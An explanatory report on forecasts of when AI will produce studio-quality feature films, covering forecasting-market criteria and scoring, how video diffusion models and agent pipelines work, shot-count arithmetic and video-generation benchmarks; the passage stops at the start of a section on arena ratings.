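# When Will AI Produce Feature Films of Professional Quality? Forecasts, Their Track Record and the Evidence from Generated Video

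## What would count as an AI-made feature film of professional quality?

A feature film is a film long enough to be the main programme in a cinema. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, counts anything over 40 minutes, and most features in cinemas run for 80 to 120 minutes. Until recently, making one required cameras and actors, or animators. Footage can now also come from video models, which are AI systems that generate moving images (often with sound) from text, pictures or other video. Since at least 2022, people have tried to forecast when such systems will match the work of a professional studio, including thousands who have bet or stated probabilities on public forecasting sites.

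Their answers are hard to compare, because "AI makes a feature film" can describe at least three different events.

### Three different events

Fully generated feature films already exist. AI makes all their images, though people may write, direct, select, voice and edit. CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) covers one, Zack London's *Gods Don't Give Gifts*. About 31 people worked on it 60 hours a week for a year, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). Whether it was the first depends on the definition. In *Notes on the Genesis Run*, the filmmaker Hooroo Jackson claims that his own *Window Seat*, which premiered in July 2023, was the first fully AI feature.

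A one-prompt film is much harder to make. An AI system produces the whole feature from a short written request, and nobody picks the best take or repairs the cut. Forecasters usually add that the result must be studio-comparable, meaning roughly as good as a big-budget studio film in image, sound, acting and story. The system can be a single model or a production pipeline, a chain of tools in which a language model writes the script and a video model generates each shot, provided that no person works between the request and the finished film.

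An AI film might also win a large audience or critics' praise. Either would depend on taste, marketing and access to screens as well as on technology.

A one-prompt film is by definition fully generated, but otherwise none of these events guarantees another. A laboratory could build a system that makes excellent films on request but never release any of them, so they would have no audience. A team of thirty could top the streaming charts with generated pictures even if no system can make a watchable film alone. Someone who predicts "AI films by 2028" may therefore be right about one of these events and wrong about another.

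### The parts of professional quality

"Professional quality" covers at least seven things that a viewer can judge separately. Image is what a single frame looks like, including its light, detail and faces. Motion is whether bodies and objects move as they should. Continuity is whether people, costumes, voices and rooms stay the same across cuts. Sound covers speech, effects and music. Performance is acting, which requires a character to seem to want something as well as move plausibly. Story is whether events follow from one another and matter. Editing is the order, length and rhythm of the shots.

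A film can do well on some of these parts and badly on others. *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own*, a hobbyist's report from July 2026, describes an attempt to have AI models adapt a William Hope Hodgson novel with as little human help as possible. The film reached feature length, at about 108 minutes, but its maker judged it a failure by the standards of cinema. One viewer found most scenes physically plausible and the audio fairly decent, but saw almost no continuity between cuts and often no reason for what was happening. The maker had different complaints. Faces were a constant struggle, the video model gave dialogue to the wrong character, and the language model scripted thirty seconds of narration for forty seconds of footage. A single score for "quality" would hide most of these differences, and it would mislead because a feature with an incoherent plot is bad even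 if its images are superb.

The part of a film that decides whether it seems professional can change as the other parts improve. In mid-2026 a TechRadar critic reviewed a parody horror trailer in *The quality of AI movies is already good enough* and reported ignoring the visuals and judging the jokes, pacing and story instead. FutureSearch, a company that publishes AI-written forecasts, likewise says the hard parts of making a film from one prompt are narrative coherence, emotional effect, continuity and editing rhythm. Some question-writers have tried to cover the separate parts of a film in their rules. The criteria for *Will it be possible to generate a 1h+ movie from a book* address dialogue, consistent voices and music separately, and leave entertainment value to a poll.

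The standard may also rise. *Full automation is a slippery metric*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of visual effects, where automation came with higher standards, more effects shots and more jobs for artists. If studios use AI to make their own films more lavish, "as good as a studio film" will be a harder standard to meet in 2030 than it was in 2022.

### Four public questions

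Forecasting sites deal with this vagueness through resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether an event has happened. Four questions show how much these criteria can vary.

The best-known forecasting question is Manifold's *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full…*, a market that the blogger Scott Alexander created on a site where people bet play money. The rest of the title specifies a "high-quality movie to a prompt", and the example prompt requests a 120-minute crossover of Star Trek and Star Wars. The film should be "more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film". It need not fool everyone into thinking people made it, "as long as it's pretty good". The system need not be public, so long as someone confirms that it exists.

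Traders have argued over nearly every phrase. One said a film with small visual glitches could still be "pretty good" if it stays coherent and watchable, and another replied that it has to seem like a real movie. One asked whether "a prompt" could be anything that fits into a model's input, including a complete screenplay, while others thought that the AI must write its own script. A third dispute concerned pipelines. One trader suggested allowing any amount of prior wiring if one person could then make one film with 20 seconds of prompting, or a thousand films with 20,000 seconds. This is a trader's interpretation and not a ruling, but it usefully distinguishes a system that makes films from a team that has made one. The wording also doesn't cover a system that might make a good film for some requests and fail at others, a gap that Manifold's *In 2030, which of the following prompts will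 an AI be able…* is meant to address.

A companion market shows how much forecasts depend on the quality standard. Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality…* keeps the one-prompt condition but lowers the standard to *The Room*, a famously bad film from 2003. The film needs only a minimally coherent plot and must not be too painful to watch to the end. One trader was surprised to see this market's price at almost twice that of the main market.

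Another Manifold question has much longer resolution criteria. The film must run for at least 90 minutes. AI must write any script and produce all images and sound, without cameras, microphones or actors. A person may type up to 2,048 characters and test several finished films on focus groups, but may not stitch scenes together or pick the best next shot. The film must then go on paid release to a broad public. The standard for quality is a 2022 Hollywood film that cost more than $100 million, and if people disagree, a majority in a random survey of 100 people can decide.

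Fixing the year stops the standard from drifting, which is an advantage over the one-prompt market. But the 2022 films that qualify include both *Top Gun: Maverick* and *Moonfall*, which would be much easier to match. The survey is also imprecise. If 55% of the public would call the film good enough, a random sample of a hundred people would still fail to produce a majority about one time in five.

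The other two questions are on Metaculus, where forecasters state probabilities instead of trading. One of them, *When will an original, wholly AI-generated feature film rank #1 on a…* (2022), concerns a popular streaming service. It uses the film's public chart position instead of a judgment of its quality. The headline doesn't specify how much "wholly" covers, how popular the service has to be, or whether a day at the top is enough. A film could also reach #1 because viewers are curious about it.

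Metaculus' *When will AI wholly create an original, critically-acclaimed feature film* (2023) still requires the film to be made wholly by AI, but it replaces the chart with critical acclaim. Acclaim has no agreed measure. Review averages or awards could stand in for it, but awards have entry rules. *Oscars say AI cannot win awards for acting and writing* (Wellings, 2026) describes the Academy's requirement that performances and scripts be human. In November 2026 the Academy ruled *Gods Don't Give Gifts* ineligible for the animated feature Oscar, and the producer planned to appeal, according to *An Ai-generated movie has been excluded from the Oscar race* (El Khyat, 2026). The film is not among the 38 titles in the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category* (2026). If acclaim meant Oscars for writing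 and acting, a film written and performed by an AI could not earn it under these rules, however good it was.

| Question | What people may do | Standard | Release | Main matters of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-prompt market | Write a short request | Roughly a big-budget studio film | None needed | "Pretty good"; length of the prompt; range of prompts |
| 2022 yardstick | Write up to 2,048 characters; test finished films | A 2022 film costing over $100 million | Paid, to a broad public | Which 2022 film; how to run the survey |
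| Streaming rank | Depends on "wholly" | Number one in a chart | A popular streaming service | "Wholly", "original", "popular" |
| Critical acclaim | Depends on "wholly" | Praise from critics | Enough for critics to see it | "Wholly", "original", "acclaimed" |

Numerical thresholds do not necessarily solve the problem. The rules of Manifold's *In which year will an AI-generated movie become the first major box…* require AI to supply at least 99% of the script and core creative content and 95% of the imagery. A studio could perhaps count frames to check the imagery, but it is hard to see how anyone would count narrative choices to check the 99% threshold.

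A better test of a question is whether a stranger could settle it. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), an AI system screened questions partly on whether the source needed to resolve them was 99% certain to exist and whether a person could resolve them within 10 minutes. The streaming question comes closest to passing, at least for the chart position. The one-prompt market fails because someone would have to watch the film and defend an opinion of it.

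### One invented film, four verdicts

In an imaginary 95-minute film, *Low Tide*, every image comes from a video model. A human director wrote the script, chose among thousands of generated clips and cut them together, and actors recorded the voices. The reviews are excellent, and the film spends a week at number one on a large streaming service.

*Low Tide* is a fully generated feature that has found an audience and won over critics. It doesn't meet the criteria of the one-prompt market, because making a second film would take the director another year. Its success might still move the market's price, as evidence that image quality is no longer the obstacle.

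The film meets the 2022 standard's requirements for length and paid release. It fails because a human wrote the script, actors provided the voices and the director selected the shots. Any one of these would disqualify it, so there would be no need to convene the hundred people.

*Low Tide* meets the streaming question's criteria if "wholly AI-generated" describes only the pictures, but not if it also covers the script and the voices. Forecasters who had assumed different readings would have been predicting different things. The film seems less likely to qualify for the acclaim question, because "wholly create", the wording in that question's headline, is an odd description of AI's role in a film with a human writer and director. Newspapers would meanwhile report, fairly, that an AI film was the most watched in the country.

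### How to read a forecast

Forecasts of this kind give either a probability that an event will happen by a fixed date or a spread of possible dates.

A market price is a forecast of the first form. A YES share in a Manifold market pays one unit of play money if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 0.26 corresponds to a probability of 26%. The one-prompt market stood at that price in April 2026. Anyone who disagrees with the price has a reason to trade. One automated trader estimated the chance at 12 to 15% and bet on NO when the price was 28.5%. A NO share then cost 0.715 and was worth 0.865 at the midpoint of the trader's estimate.

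The price is still an imperfect estimate of the probability. In the low-quality market, a trader complained that skilled traders avoid questions that tie up their stake for years, which leaves mistakes uncorrected. Where the criteria are loose, the price also depends on how traders expect the question to be judged. A trader in the one-prompt market pointed out that part of the bet is on how Alexander will rule.

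Each of Metaculus's two questions produces a spread of dates. The median is the date by which forecasters think the event is as likely as not to have happened, and the lower and upper quartiles are the dates by which they give it a 25% and a 75% chance. In March 2025, the median for the acclaim question was July 2030, with quartiles of July 2027 and December 2035. Quoting only "2030" would omit the most informative part, the one-in-four chance that forecasters gave to a date after 2035. The same forecast included a 4.4% chance of a date before January 2024, which had already passed. Some people had probably never updated their forecasts.

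Once an event has or has not happened, the Brier score measures how good a stated probability was. It is the squared gap between the probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-generated film or episode be released by Netflix, Hulu, Disney+* (2023) had until September 2023 to judge whether a major streaming service would release an AI-generated work of at least 20 minutes. Their final forecast was 1%, and no service released one, so they scored (0.01 − 0)² = 0.0001. A forecast of 26% would have scored 0.0676, or 0.5476 if a service had released one.

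Because the error is squared, forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating or hedging. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the expected score of a forecast *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Only the first term depends on the forecaster, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. A single score is weak evidence of skill, though, because a bad forecast can score well by luck, and a near-perfect score is unremarkable when almost everyone thought the event impossible in the time allowed.

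## How is a film made with AI, and what limits it?

An AI film is made from many clips, the continuous pieces of video that a model produces in one generation. Clips last seconds and features last about 100 minutes, but ordinary films also consist of short pieces, so clip length is less of an obstacle than making a thousand or more clips look and sound as if they belong to the same film.

### How a video model makes a clip

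Companies publish little about their best video models, but *Wan* (2025) describes Alibaba's open model Wan in detail. Researchers were still experimenting on the model in November 2026.

Wan works on compressed video. A five-second clip at 16 frames per second has 81 frames, including an extra opening frame, and at 1280 by 720 pixels it holds about 224 million colour values. An autoencoder, a network that learns to shrink video and rebuild it, reduces these to about 4.8 million numbers. It merges every four frames after the opening one into a single frame, and shrinks each frame eightfold in height and width. Formats such as JPEG also save space, but they can obscure the structure that a generative model has to learn, as Sander Dieleman of Google DeepMind explained in a talk for the conference series AI Engineer (2026).

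A second network creates new video in this compressed form. To train it, engineers take a real compressed video *x*₁ and some random noise *x*₀ and mix them:

*x*ₜ = *t* · *x*₁ + (1 − *t*) · *x*₀

At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the video. The network receives the mixture, *t* and a description of the video, and learns to predict *x*₁ − *x*₀, the direction from the noise to the video. To make a clip, the system starts from fresh noise, moves a small way in the predicted direction and predicts again, usually for about 50 steps. The autoencoder then turns the result back into frames. Models that remove noise in this way are called diffusion models.

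Every part of the clip has to agree with every other part. A hand in the fourth second should belong to the arm in the first. The network, a transformer, handles this through attention: it divides the compressed video into small blocks called tokens and compares each token with all the others, across the picture and across time. For a clip of 1 + *T* frames, *H* pixels high and *W* pixels wide, Wan's number of tokens is

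*N* = (1 + *T*/4) × *H*/16 × *W*/16

The five-second clip has 21 × 45 × 80 = 75,600 tokens. In every layer at every step, the network compares each token with all the tokens, which makes 75,600², or about 5.7 billion, pairs. A clip twice as long has nearly twice as many tokens and therefore nearly four times as many pairs.

| Length in one pass | Tokens | Pairs, relative to 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
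| 5 seconds | 75,600 | 1 |
| 10 seconds | 147,600 | 3.8 |
| 1 minute | 867,600 | 132 |
| 100 minutes | 86.4 million | 1.3 million |

Generating the 100 minutes as 1,200 separate five-second clips would require only 1,200 times as many pairs as one clip, about a thousandth of the number needed for a single pass.

Total computation grows somewhat more slowly than the table suggests, because the rest of the network scales with *N*, not its square. In long clips, though, attention takes up most of the generation time. *WaveAlign* (Dai, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a share of 86% for a Wan clip of 401 frames, about 25 seconds. Timings in *Veda* (2026) follow the square almost exactly. When the number of tokens in one layer rose 4.9-fold, from 50,220 to 245,760, the layer's running time rose 24-fold.

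Engineers can reduce this computation by skipping the comparisons that matter least, a technique called sparse attention. In *Every Query Routes Itself*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put the time to generate a five-second Wan clip at 28 minutes on one H100, a data-centre chip from Nvidia. Their sparse method ran 1.66 to 2.10 times as fast on four models, and they detected no loss of quality on a standard test. The gain in length is much smaller, because where computation grows with the square of length, doubling the speed allows only about 40% more video in the same time. According to *Vorch-Director* (2026), one pass of full attention cannot reach the scale of minutes.

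### How many shots a film needs

Films rarely go a minute without a cut. A shot is an unbroken stretch of film between two cuts, and Cutting (2016), in *The evolution of pace in popular movies*, counted shots by going through popular English-language films frame by frame. In 60 films from 1990 to 2015 the average shot lasted 4.3 seconds. At that pace, a film of 100 minutes needs

6,000 seconds ÷ 4.3 seconds ≈ 1,395 shots

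The running time is typical, since films in 2024 averaged 103.6 minutes, according to ScreenCrush. The pace probably still holds too, because shots grew shorter for decades but stopped doing so around 2000, as Salt (2022) found in *end of the Great Speed-Up*. In *How many shots are in the average movie?*, Follows found a lower count in a broader sample. Volunteers' measurements of films from 1997 to 2016 gave a mean of 1,045 shots, ranging from 491 for documentaries to 1,913 for action films.

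Most shots are shorter than the average, because a few long takes pull it up. In *Ace Ventura: Pet Detective* the mean shot lasts 4.7 seconds and the median only 2.7, according to an analysis on Cinemetrics, a site that collects film measurements. *Match Cutting* (2022) presents data on 21,205 film shots, three quarters of which lasted less than 8.1 seconds.

A rough estimate for the 100-minute film assumes that its shot lengths follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for quantities with a few very large values, and that the ratio of mean to median is the same as in *Ace Ventura*. About 13% of the shots, or 180, would then run longer than 8 seconds, and about 2%, or 30, longer than 20 seconds. A model with eight-second clips could therefore generate about 1,200 of the 1,395 shots as single clips, and a model with twenty-second clips could generate nearly all of them.

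Long shots make up a larger share of the running time than of the shot count. On the same assumptions, nearly half of the running time is in shots longer than 8 seconds, and about 18% is in shots longer than 20. How much this matters depends on the director. Follows compares *Transformers: Revenge of the Fallen*, which has 2,503 shots and none longer than 36 seconds, with Woody Allen's *Whatever Works*, which has 318 shots, one lasting almost three minutes. Today's clips suit the first style much better. An AI filmmaker can also cut more often, so clip length limits which kinds of film are practical more than whether a film can be made at all.

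### Longer takes, and why they decay

The main technique for a film that needs long takes is autoregressive generation. The model makes the video in order, a few frames at a time, and each new chunk depends only on what came before. The longest takes in cinema test this technique severely. *Rolling Sink* (2026) cites one of 16.5 minutes, a dialogue in Steve McQueen's *Hunger*.

Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models*, showed how to turn an ordinary diffusion model into one that generates video quickly and in sequence. They used a "teacher" model that processes a whole ten-second clip at once to train a "student", CausVid, which generates video in chunks without attending to later ones. CausVid needs four denoising steps per chunk and reuses stored calculations from earlier chunks. It produced the first frames of a low-resolution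 video after 1.3 seconds, while the teacher took 219 seconds to produce any. Because CausVid's attention covers a fixed window of earlier video, each chunk takes about the same amount of computation, and the total grows in proportion to the video's length.

Quality held for about 30 seconds. A 14-minute example came out slightly overexposed, and Yin and colleagues acknowledged that very long videos still degraded.

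Much of the trouble arises because a model that generates video in chunks is trained to continue real video but in use continues its own output, flaws included. If one chunk is slightly too warm in colour, the next starts from that warmer picture and may add to the error. In a model that processes the whole clip at once, later frames can influence earlier ones, but *Goodbye Drift* (2026) points out that a model working chunk by chunk has no later frames to correct the current chunk. *FreqForcing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that as errors build up, colours drift, motion stalls and eventually the picture collapses.

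Frame numbering is another source of error. Video models label each frame with its position in time, and if a model was trained on five-second clips, its training included no frame numbered 1,000. *Helios* (2026) avoids such numbers by counting positions relative to the section being generated, however long the full video is.

Researchers have tried several ways to make the earlier frames a model sees in training resemble those it sees in use. According to the survey in *InfinityEdit* (2026), some damage the earlier frames during training, some store the model's past errors and feed them back, and some train the model to continue its own output. Self Forcing, a widely used method from 2025, takes the last approach. According to *HiAR* (2026), its weakness is that each chunk of video is passed to the next as a finished picture, so the model treats any mistakes in it as reliable. Self Forcing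 also relies on a teacher model that can judge only five seconds of video at a time. *Context Forcing* (2026) replaces it with a teacher that has access to the full history.

In *Trajectory Forcing* (2026), each chunk of video passes its intermediate denoising stages to the next, along with the finished picture. The test videos ran for 30 seconds, six times the training length. Image quality changed by 1.38 points between the first and last segments, compared with 2.21 for Self Forcing and 4.36 for a related method, Causal Forcing. HiAR's videos also stayed stable in this comparison, but they contained little motion. A small change in quality can therefore result from a lack of motion, and a film scene needs both motion and stability.

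Other methods produce much longer videos. Li and colleagues extended models trained on five-second clips to several minutes without retraining them. Their method takes the slowly varying parts of the picture from fixed early frames and the fine changes from recent ones. Many systems use a related device, the attention sink, which keeps the opening frames as a permanent reference. *LoL* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of these systems, LongLive and Self-Forcing++, could reach 4 minutes and 15 seconds. In both, the picture jumped back to the opening frames at the same points in every video, whatever the prompt.

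Cui and colleagues traced the jumps to how these models encode time, using repeating waves of different frequencies. At certain distances the waves line up again, and a new frame gets almost the same time code as an opening frame. Shifting the frequencies slightly in different parts of the network suppressed the jumps. With a few further changes, a fairly small model generated up to 12 hours of continuous video.

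The twelve-hour video that Cui and colleagues show is longer than any ordinary feature, but it follows a wingsuit flyer through a mountain valley. Apart from the opening frames, the model's attention in their tests reached back over at most 12 compressed frames, about three seconds of video. The model would therefore soon lose all information about a character who entered after the opening and then left the picture. The result shows that a model can keep a picture stable almost indefinitely, but it would need a different kind of memory for a scene in which someone returns with the letter she took away ten minutes earlier.

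### Continuity across cuts

A cut increases that need. When the view changes from a woman at a front door to the hallway behind it, almost every pixel changes at once, but her face, her coat and the door must stay the same. Researchers mostly use one of three approaches, which *EM-Vid* (2026) and *Memento* (2026) compare.

The most modular approach starts with still images. A person or an image model prepares a matching set, with one or more for each shot, and a video model animates them. This works with existing tools, and a filmmaker can reject a bad still before paying to generate video. But the approach usually handles only a few recurring subjects, as *EM-Vid* notes, and the clips have little influence on one another during generation, so small details can drift even if the stills match perfectly.

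Joint generation avoids this by producing several shots in a single denoising process, with a separate prompt for each shot, so that every shot can influence the others. The drawback is again the computation that attention requires, since with full attention twenty five-second shots need as much as one 100-second clip.

The third approach generates shots one after another and keeps a compact memory of the earlier ones. It scales best, if the memory stores the right information. *VideoMemory* (2026) has separate stores for characters, props and backgrounds, and in its showcase example a feather keeps its appearance in shots 2, 10 and 12 despite large changes of scene and viewpoint. But if a character first appears small and blurred, that poor view may become the reference for the rest of the story. *GroundShot* (2026) deals with this by generating shots out of story order, so that good views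 of each character or object come first.

In many stories, the appearance of characters and objects has to change, and the changes have to last. If a coat tears in one scene, it should stay torn in the next. In *CaT-Movie* (2026), a language model writes a storyboard for the whole story, and ordinary program code keeps track of such changes from shot to shot. The storyboard also determines which earlier frames the video model should receive for each new shot. The need for change also makes consistency awkward to measure, because some common scores favour a system that pastes in the same view of a character each time. *EM-Vid* introduces two scores meant to avoid that bias.

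A film's sound has to match the picture and stay consistent from one clip to the next. Google's Veo and Lightricks' open model LTX-2.3 generate the soundtrack in the same pass as the picture, according to Scrimba's *Text to Video AI* (2026). This makes it easier to match speech to lips within a clip, but it does not ensure that a character has the same voice in the next one. *CineAGI* (2026) gives each character a voice profile and a face before generating any shots. *UnityShots* (2026), which builds on LTX-2.3, keeps one memory of the opening shot and another of the shot just finished. It updates both at each cut according to how abruptly the picture changes and where the beat of the music falls.

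### From script to finished film

Filmmakers combine these tools in a production pipeline. The director of *Low Tide*, the invented film from the first section, might first break the script into a shot list that gives each shot's framing, action, dialogue and length. The director then makes portraits of each character from several angles and views of the harbour and the house, followed by an opening still for every shot. A video model turns the stills into clips. The actors record their lines, and the director matches the voices to the characters' mouth movements. Someone then watches the clips, regenerates the failed ones with altered prompts, and edits the best takes together with music and effects.

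Working studios follow much the same order. *AI Video Goes Mainstream* describes how the Dor Brothers use ChatGPT and other chatbots to turn ideas into prompts, generate still images from the prompts, and animate the images with Runway Gen-4 or Google's Veo 3. Figures for discarded footage are rare, but the same article reports that the studio Genre.ai generated 300 to 400 clips for an advertisement for Kalshi, a prediction market, and kept 15. If all the clips were equally long and those kept were used in full, the shooting ratio (the minutes generated for each minute kept) was between 20 and 27.

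At that ratio, the film of 1,395 shots needs between 28,000 and 37,000 clips. Computing power would not rule this out, since 540 to 720 H100 chips could generate them in a day even at 28 minutes per five-second clip, the slow rate for Wan without sparse attention. One person could watch every clip once in 39 to 52 hours. Judging them takes longer, because a take that looks good alone may not fit the takes on either side of it. The ratio is uncertain because it comes from one advertisement made with the tools of 2025. Better models should waste fewer clips, but a feature has far more takes that must match.

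Part of the waste comes from weak control. A video model learns what words mean from the captions on its training videos, and those captions often describe camera work badly. *Wan* reports that even leading language models of the time struggled to recognise camera angles and movements, so the team labelled a set of videos for this purpose. Users also write much shorter prompts than the captions the model trained on, so a language model expands each request before the video model receives it. In one of *Wan*'s examples, the user asks for a Viking fighting a mammoth with an axe, and the language model adds leather armour, a horned helmet and a high camera angle.

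Such additions are welcome in a single clip, but in shot 412 of a film they may be errors, because earlier shots have already shown what the Viking wears. Filmmakers can specify more with longer prompts and key images, but a key image fixes only how a shot begins, not how an actor turns her head or how long she hesitates before answering. A director on a set can ask for the same take with a longer pause, while someone working with generated clips may have to generate the whole take again, which could spoil the parts that were already good.

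### Agents in place of the crew

To make a film from one prompt, software must also do the director's work. VideoDirectorGPT used a language model to plan several scenes in 2023, and researchers have since built many systems that split a film crew's jobs among language-model agents. *CamPilot* (2026) surveys several of them, including some with director, screenwriter and cinematographer agents, and introduces an agent system that learns camera work from real films and plans it across shots.

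Newer systems handle most or all of the production process. In *Camera Artist* (2026), one agent expands an outline into a script and then storyboards for scenes and shots. A language model specially trained in cinematography translates the plot into technical descriptions, and a final agent generates the shots and joins them. *CineAGI* goes from a story idea to characters, voices, video and synchronised sound. *The Script is All You Need* (2026) starts from dialogue, which its agents turn into a detailed shooting script before video generation begins.

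Language models are well suited to this kind of planning, since scripts and shot lists are text. Keeping the pictures consistent with the plan is harder. According to *FilmWorld* (2026), a system for turning novels into films, earlier agent systems mostly work through a script scene by scene, with no shared record of where the characters are, what they look like and what has changed. *FilmWorld* adds such a record, which all its agents consult and update. *CaT-Movie* keeps a running account of the story for a similar purpose. An accurate record helps only if the video model follows it. If a coat is recorded as torn, for example, the model still has to draw the tear in the same place from a new angle.

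Small-scale test results so far are encouraging. *VideoMemory*'s consistency benchmark has 54 multi-shot cases, and the feather example runs to about a dozen shots, under 1% of the number in a typical feature. *CaT-Movie* had the highest average score and the most consistent characters on CaT-MBench, the project's own benchmark. A language model, GPT-6.1-sol, wrote the benchmark's questions and two other AI models graded the answers, so the result depends partly on what the grading models can detect. The hobbyist's feature-length Hodgson adaptation was a much longer but less controlled test, and continuity across cuts was among its main failures.

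A system that makes a film from one prompt would also need AI judges to discard the bad takes, perhaps more than nine in ten. Even if 99% of the cuts in the finished film are right, a feature with 1,395 shots, and so 1,394 cuts, would have about 14 visible mistakes. For an even chance of no mistakes, the system would have to get 99.95% of the cuts right, if mistakes occur independently. Audiences don't demand that much, and films by human crews contain continuity errors too. A lead actor's face changing 14 times would ruin the film, but viewers might not notice 14 small errors with a glass or a sleeve.

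## What do benchmarks show about the pace of improvement?

Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems, show that video models have improved fast on clips of about ten seconds. They provide much less evidence about films, because tests of stories told in many shots are newer and usually stop at about a minute or a few dozen shots.

### Statistical distance from real video

For years researchers measured progress by comparing a batch of generated clips with a batch of real ones. *Towards Accurate Generative Models of Video* (2018) introduced the best-known measure of this kind, the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). A network trained to recognise actions turns every clip into a list of numbers that describe its appearance and movement. Each batch then has a mean (*m* for the real clips, *n* for the generated ones) and a covariance matrix (*A* and *B*), which records how widely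 the numbers vary and which of them vary together. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) gives the formula:

FVD = ‖*m* − *n*‖² + Tr(*A* + *B* − 2√(√*A* · *B* · √*A*))

The first term is the squared distance between the two means. The second term compares the spreads of the two batches, using the trace (Tr), which is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FVD is better.

If each clip gave only one number, the formula would shrink to (*m* − *n*)² + (*s* − *t*)², where *s* and *t* are the standard deviations of the real and the generated clips. Suppose real clips average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. A model whose clips also average 5 but have a standard deviation of only 0.5 scores 2.25, because its clips are typical but too similar to one another. A model whose clips average 6.5 with a standard deviation of 2 also scores 2.25, because its clips are as varied as real ones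 but their average is too high. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* attributes apparent contradictions in earlier research to people reading the score as a measure of the quality of individual clips.

The size of an improvement in FVD is also easy to misread. *Beyond FVD* (2024), which proposes a replacement called JEDi, points out that FVD breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. If three batches have the same spread and means of 0, 1 and 2, the FVD is 1 between neighbours but 4 between the outer two. In this example, a model that cuts its FVD from 4 to 1 has halved the gap between the means rather than quartering it.

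FVD can't show a trend from 2018 to 2026 either. *Generating Long Videos of Dynamic Scenes* (2022) reports that small differences in implementation, even in image compression settings, change the score so much that results from different papers are not necessarily comparable. It also found that FVD is sensitive to the realism of frames and short movements but "essentially blind" to unrealistic repetition over time, so a film in which the same wave broke every four seconds could score well.

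### Automatic test suites

Later benchmarks measured separate aspects of quality. VBench, from 2024, has 16 measures, scored by small specialised models, including smooth motion, stable backgrounds and subjects that keep their appearance. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) argued in *VBench-2.0* that video models had moved beyond the "superficial faithfulness" that VBench mostly tested, meaning clean pictures and basic prompt-following. Their suite has 18 measures in five categories and adds physics, common sense, human motion and creative composition. Benchmarks often need such a successor because of saturation, which occurs when leading systems all score so high that a test no longer separates them.

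A higher benchmark score shows improvement only if people also judge the video to be better. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this for several suites in *MSVBench*. They had 20 systems turn 20 stories into multi-shot videos, and people rated the results out of 5. They then calculated the rank correlation between each suite's scores and the human ratings, where 100% means that both give the same order and about 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 58.5% for VBench and 26.3% for EvalCrafter, another early suite. For one of EvalCrafter's measures of consistency over time, it was 1.7%.

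Their own suite, which combines specialised models with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model that can also watch video, reached a 94.4% correlation with human ratings. A high correlation was easier to reach because the systems' average human ratings ranged from 1.01 to 4.11, and telling terrible videos from good ones is easier than ranking the good ones. The correlation was only 60% to 65% for picture quality, consistency and motion taken separately.

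Some individual scores are clearly misleading measures of quality. StoryDiffusion, an older system, produced videos with almost no movement, yet it scored higher than Google's Veo 3.1 on automatic face consistency (89.95 to 86.64) and even on action recognition (36.33 to 33.27). Human raters strongly preferred Veo 3.1, giving it 3.68 for consistency and 3.97 for motion, against 1.80 and 1.02 for StoryDiffusion.

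Shi and colleagues' own conclusions have a similar problem. They conclude from the automatic scores that Wan2.2-I2V, an open model from Alibaba, has caught up with commercial models in consistency. But their human raters gave it 2.86, well below the scores for Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2, which got 3.56.

Such errors would also hurt a system that makes films from one prompt, because an AI judge that rates still shots higher would discard the shots with acting in them.

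### Physical plausibility

Automatic scores remain lower for physics than for any other aspect of quality. In Shi and colleagues' suite, Gemini grades physical plausibility and physical interaction, each out of 5. Physical plausibility is whether characters move as gravity and momentum require, without floating or passing through things. Physical interaction is whether objects respond properly when something acts on them, for example by bending or breaking.

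| Model | Physical plausibility | Physical interaction | People's rating for motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | 3.67 | 2.78 | 3.97 |
| Sora 2 | 3.74 | 2.64 | 4.01 |
| Wan2.2-T2V | 3.86 | 2.87 | 3.34 |

All three models were better at generating body movements than at showing how those movements affect the surroundings. For example, a generated waiter may cross a room convincingly and then set down a tray that sinks into the table. Shi and colleagues conclude that current models mostly fill in plausible pictures and have no internal model of the objects in them.

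The open model Wan2.2-T2V has the best physics scores in the table and the lowest human rating for motion. Motion covers more than physics, so both results could be right, but small differences between the automatic grades probably mean little.

A model can also avoid physical errors by generating video in which little happens. One pipeline, which used StoryDiffusion's still images as starting points for a Wan model, had the most vigorous movement of the systems tested, at 73.80 out of 100, but a physical interaction score of only 1.24.

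These results date from early 2026, and voters now clearly prefer newer models to both Veo 3.1 and Sora 2. That preference doesn't show whether the newer models also handle trays better, because a voter may choose a clip for its lighting.

### Votes between pairs of clips

The most current evidence comes from websites where people choose between two clips that different models made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which. Artificial Analysis' *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes one of the stricter versions. Clips last 10 seconds, and evaluators must play each one for at least 8 seconds before voting. About one comparison in five is a check with an obvious answer, and the company discards every vote from a session that fails the checks. Public votes on its site do not count.

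The votes become Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If model X's rating is *d* points above model Y's, the expected share of votes for X is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For a gap of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, so X should win about 1/1.562, or 64%, of the votes. Artificial Analysis finds the ratings by fitting this formula, called the Bradley-Terry model, to all the votes at once.

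Ratings from LMArena, a rival site since renamed Arena, show how the top of the field changed during 2026. The January ratings come from LMArena's *Text-to-Video Arena* (2026), and the latest come from the table Arena (2026) published on 1 December.

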